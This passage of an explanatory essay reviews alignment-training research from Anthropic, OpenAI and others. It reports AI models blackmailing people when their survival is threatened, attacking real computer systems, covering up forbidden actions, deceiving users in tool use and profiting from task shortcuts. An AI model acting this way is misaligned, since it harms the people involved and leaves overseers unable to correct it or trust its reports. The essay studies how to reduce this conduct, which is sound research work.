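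Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits. Training worked better with quite different examples, in which the model advised a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. Learning to advise other people well thus improved the model's own conduct when its survival was at stake. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the work, reports that 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of cases like the test. It also reports that example answers without ethical reasoning cut blackmail from 22 to 15 per cent, while the same answers with the reasoning included cut it to 3 per cent.

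This fits OpenAI's finding that good conduct learned in one setting can carry over to a very different one. It also suggests a way to improve trait training, since a reward that depends only on the answer doesn't directly teach the model why the answer is good. But Kutasov and colleagues' main evidence comes from example answers and documents, not from a care reward. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* points out that no one has directly compared the two companies' approaches.

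But seven months later Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He noted that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Perfect scores on the blackmail test had evidently not ruled out other serious misconduct.

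Lindsey's judgement can be reconciled with OpenAI's results. The training improved results on 44 of 53 tests, but the gains were often small compared with the problem. On a test of deceptive tool use, the rate of misconduct fell from 91 to 68 per cent, so the model still deceived people in most cases. The weak results on newer open models also fit his view. The ordinary tasks that made up the other 95 per cent of the data may partly explain these limited effects, because if a model profits from shortcuts on those tasks, they work against the care training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. This method could be used to separate the benefit of the care examples from any harm done by the ordinary tasks.
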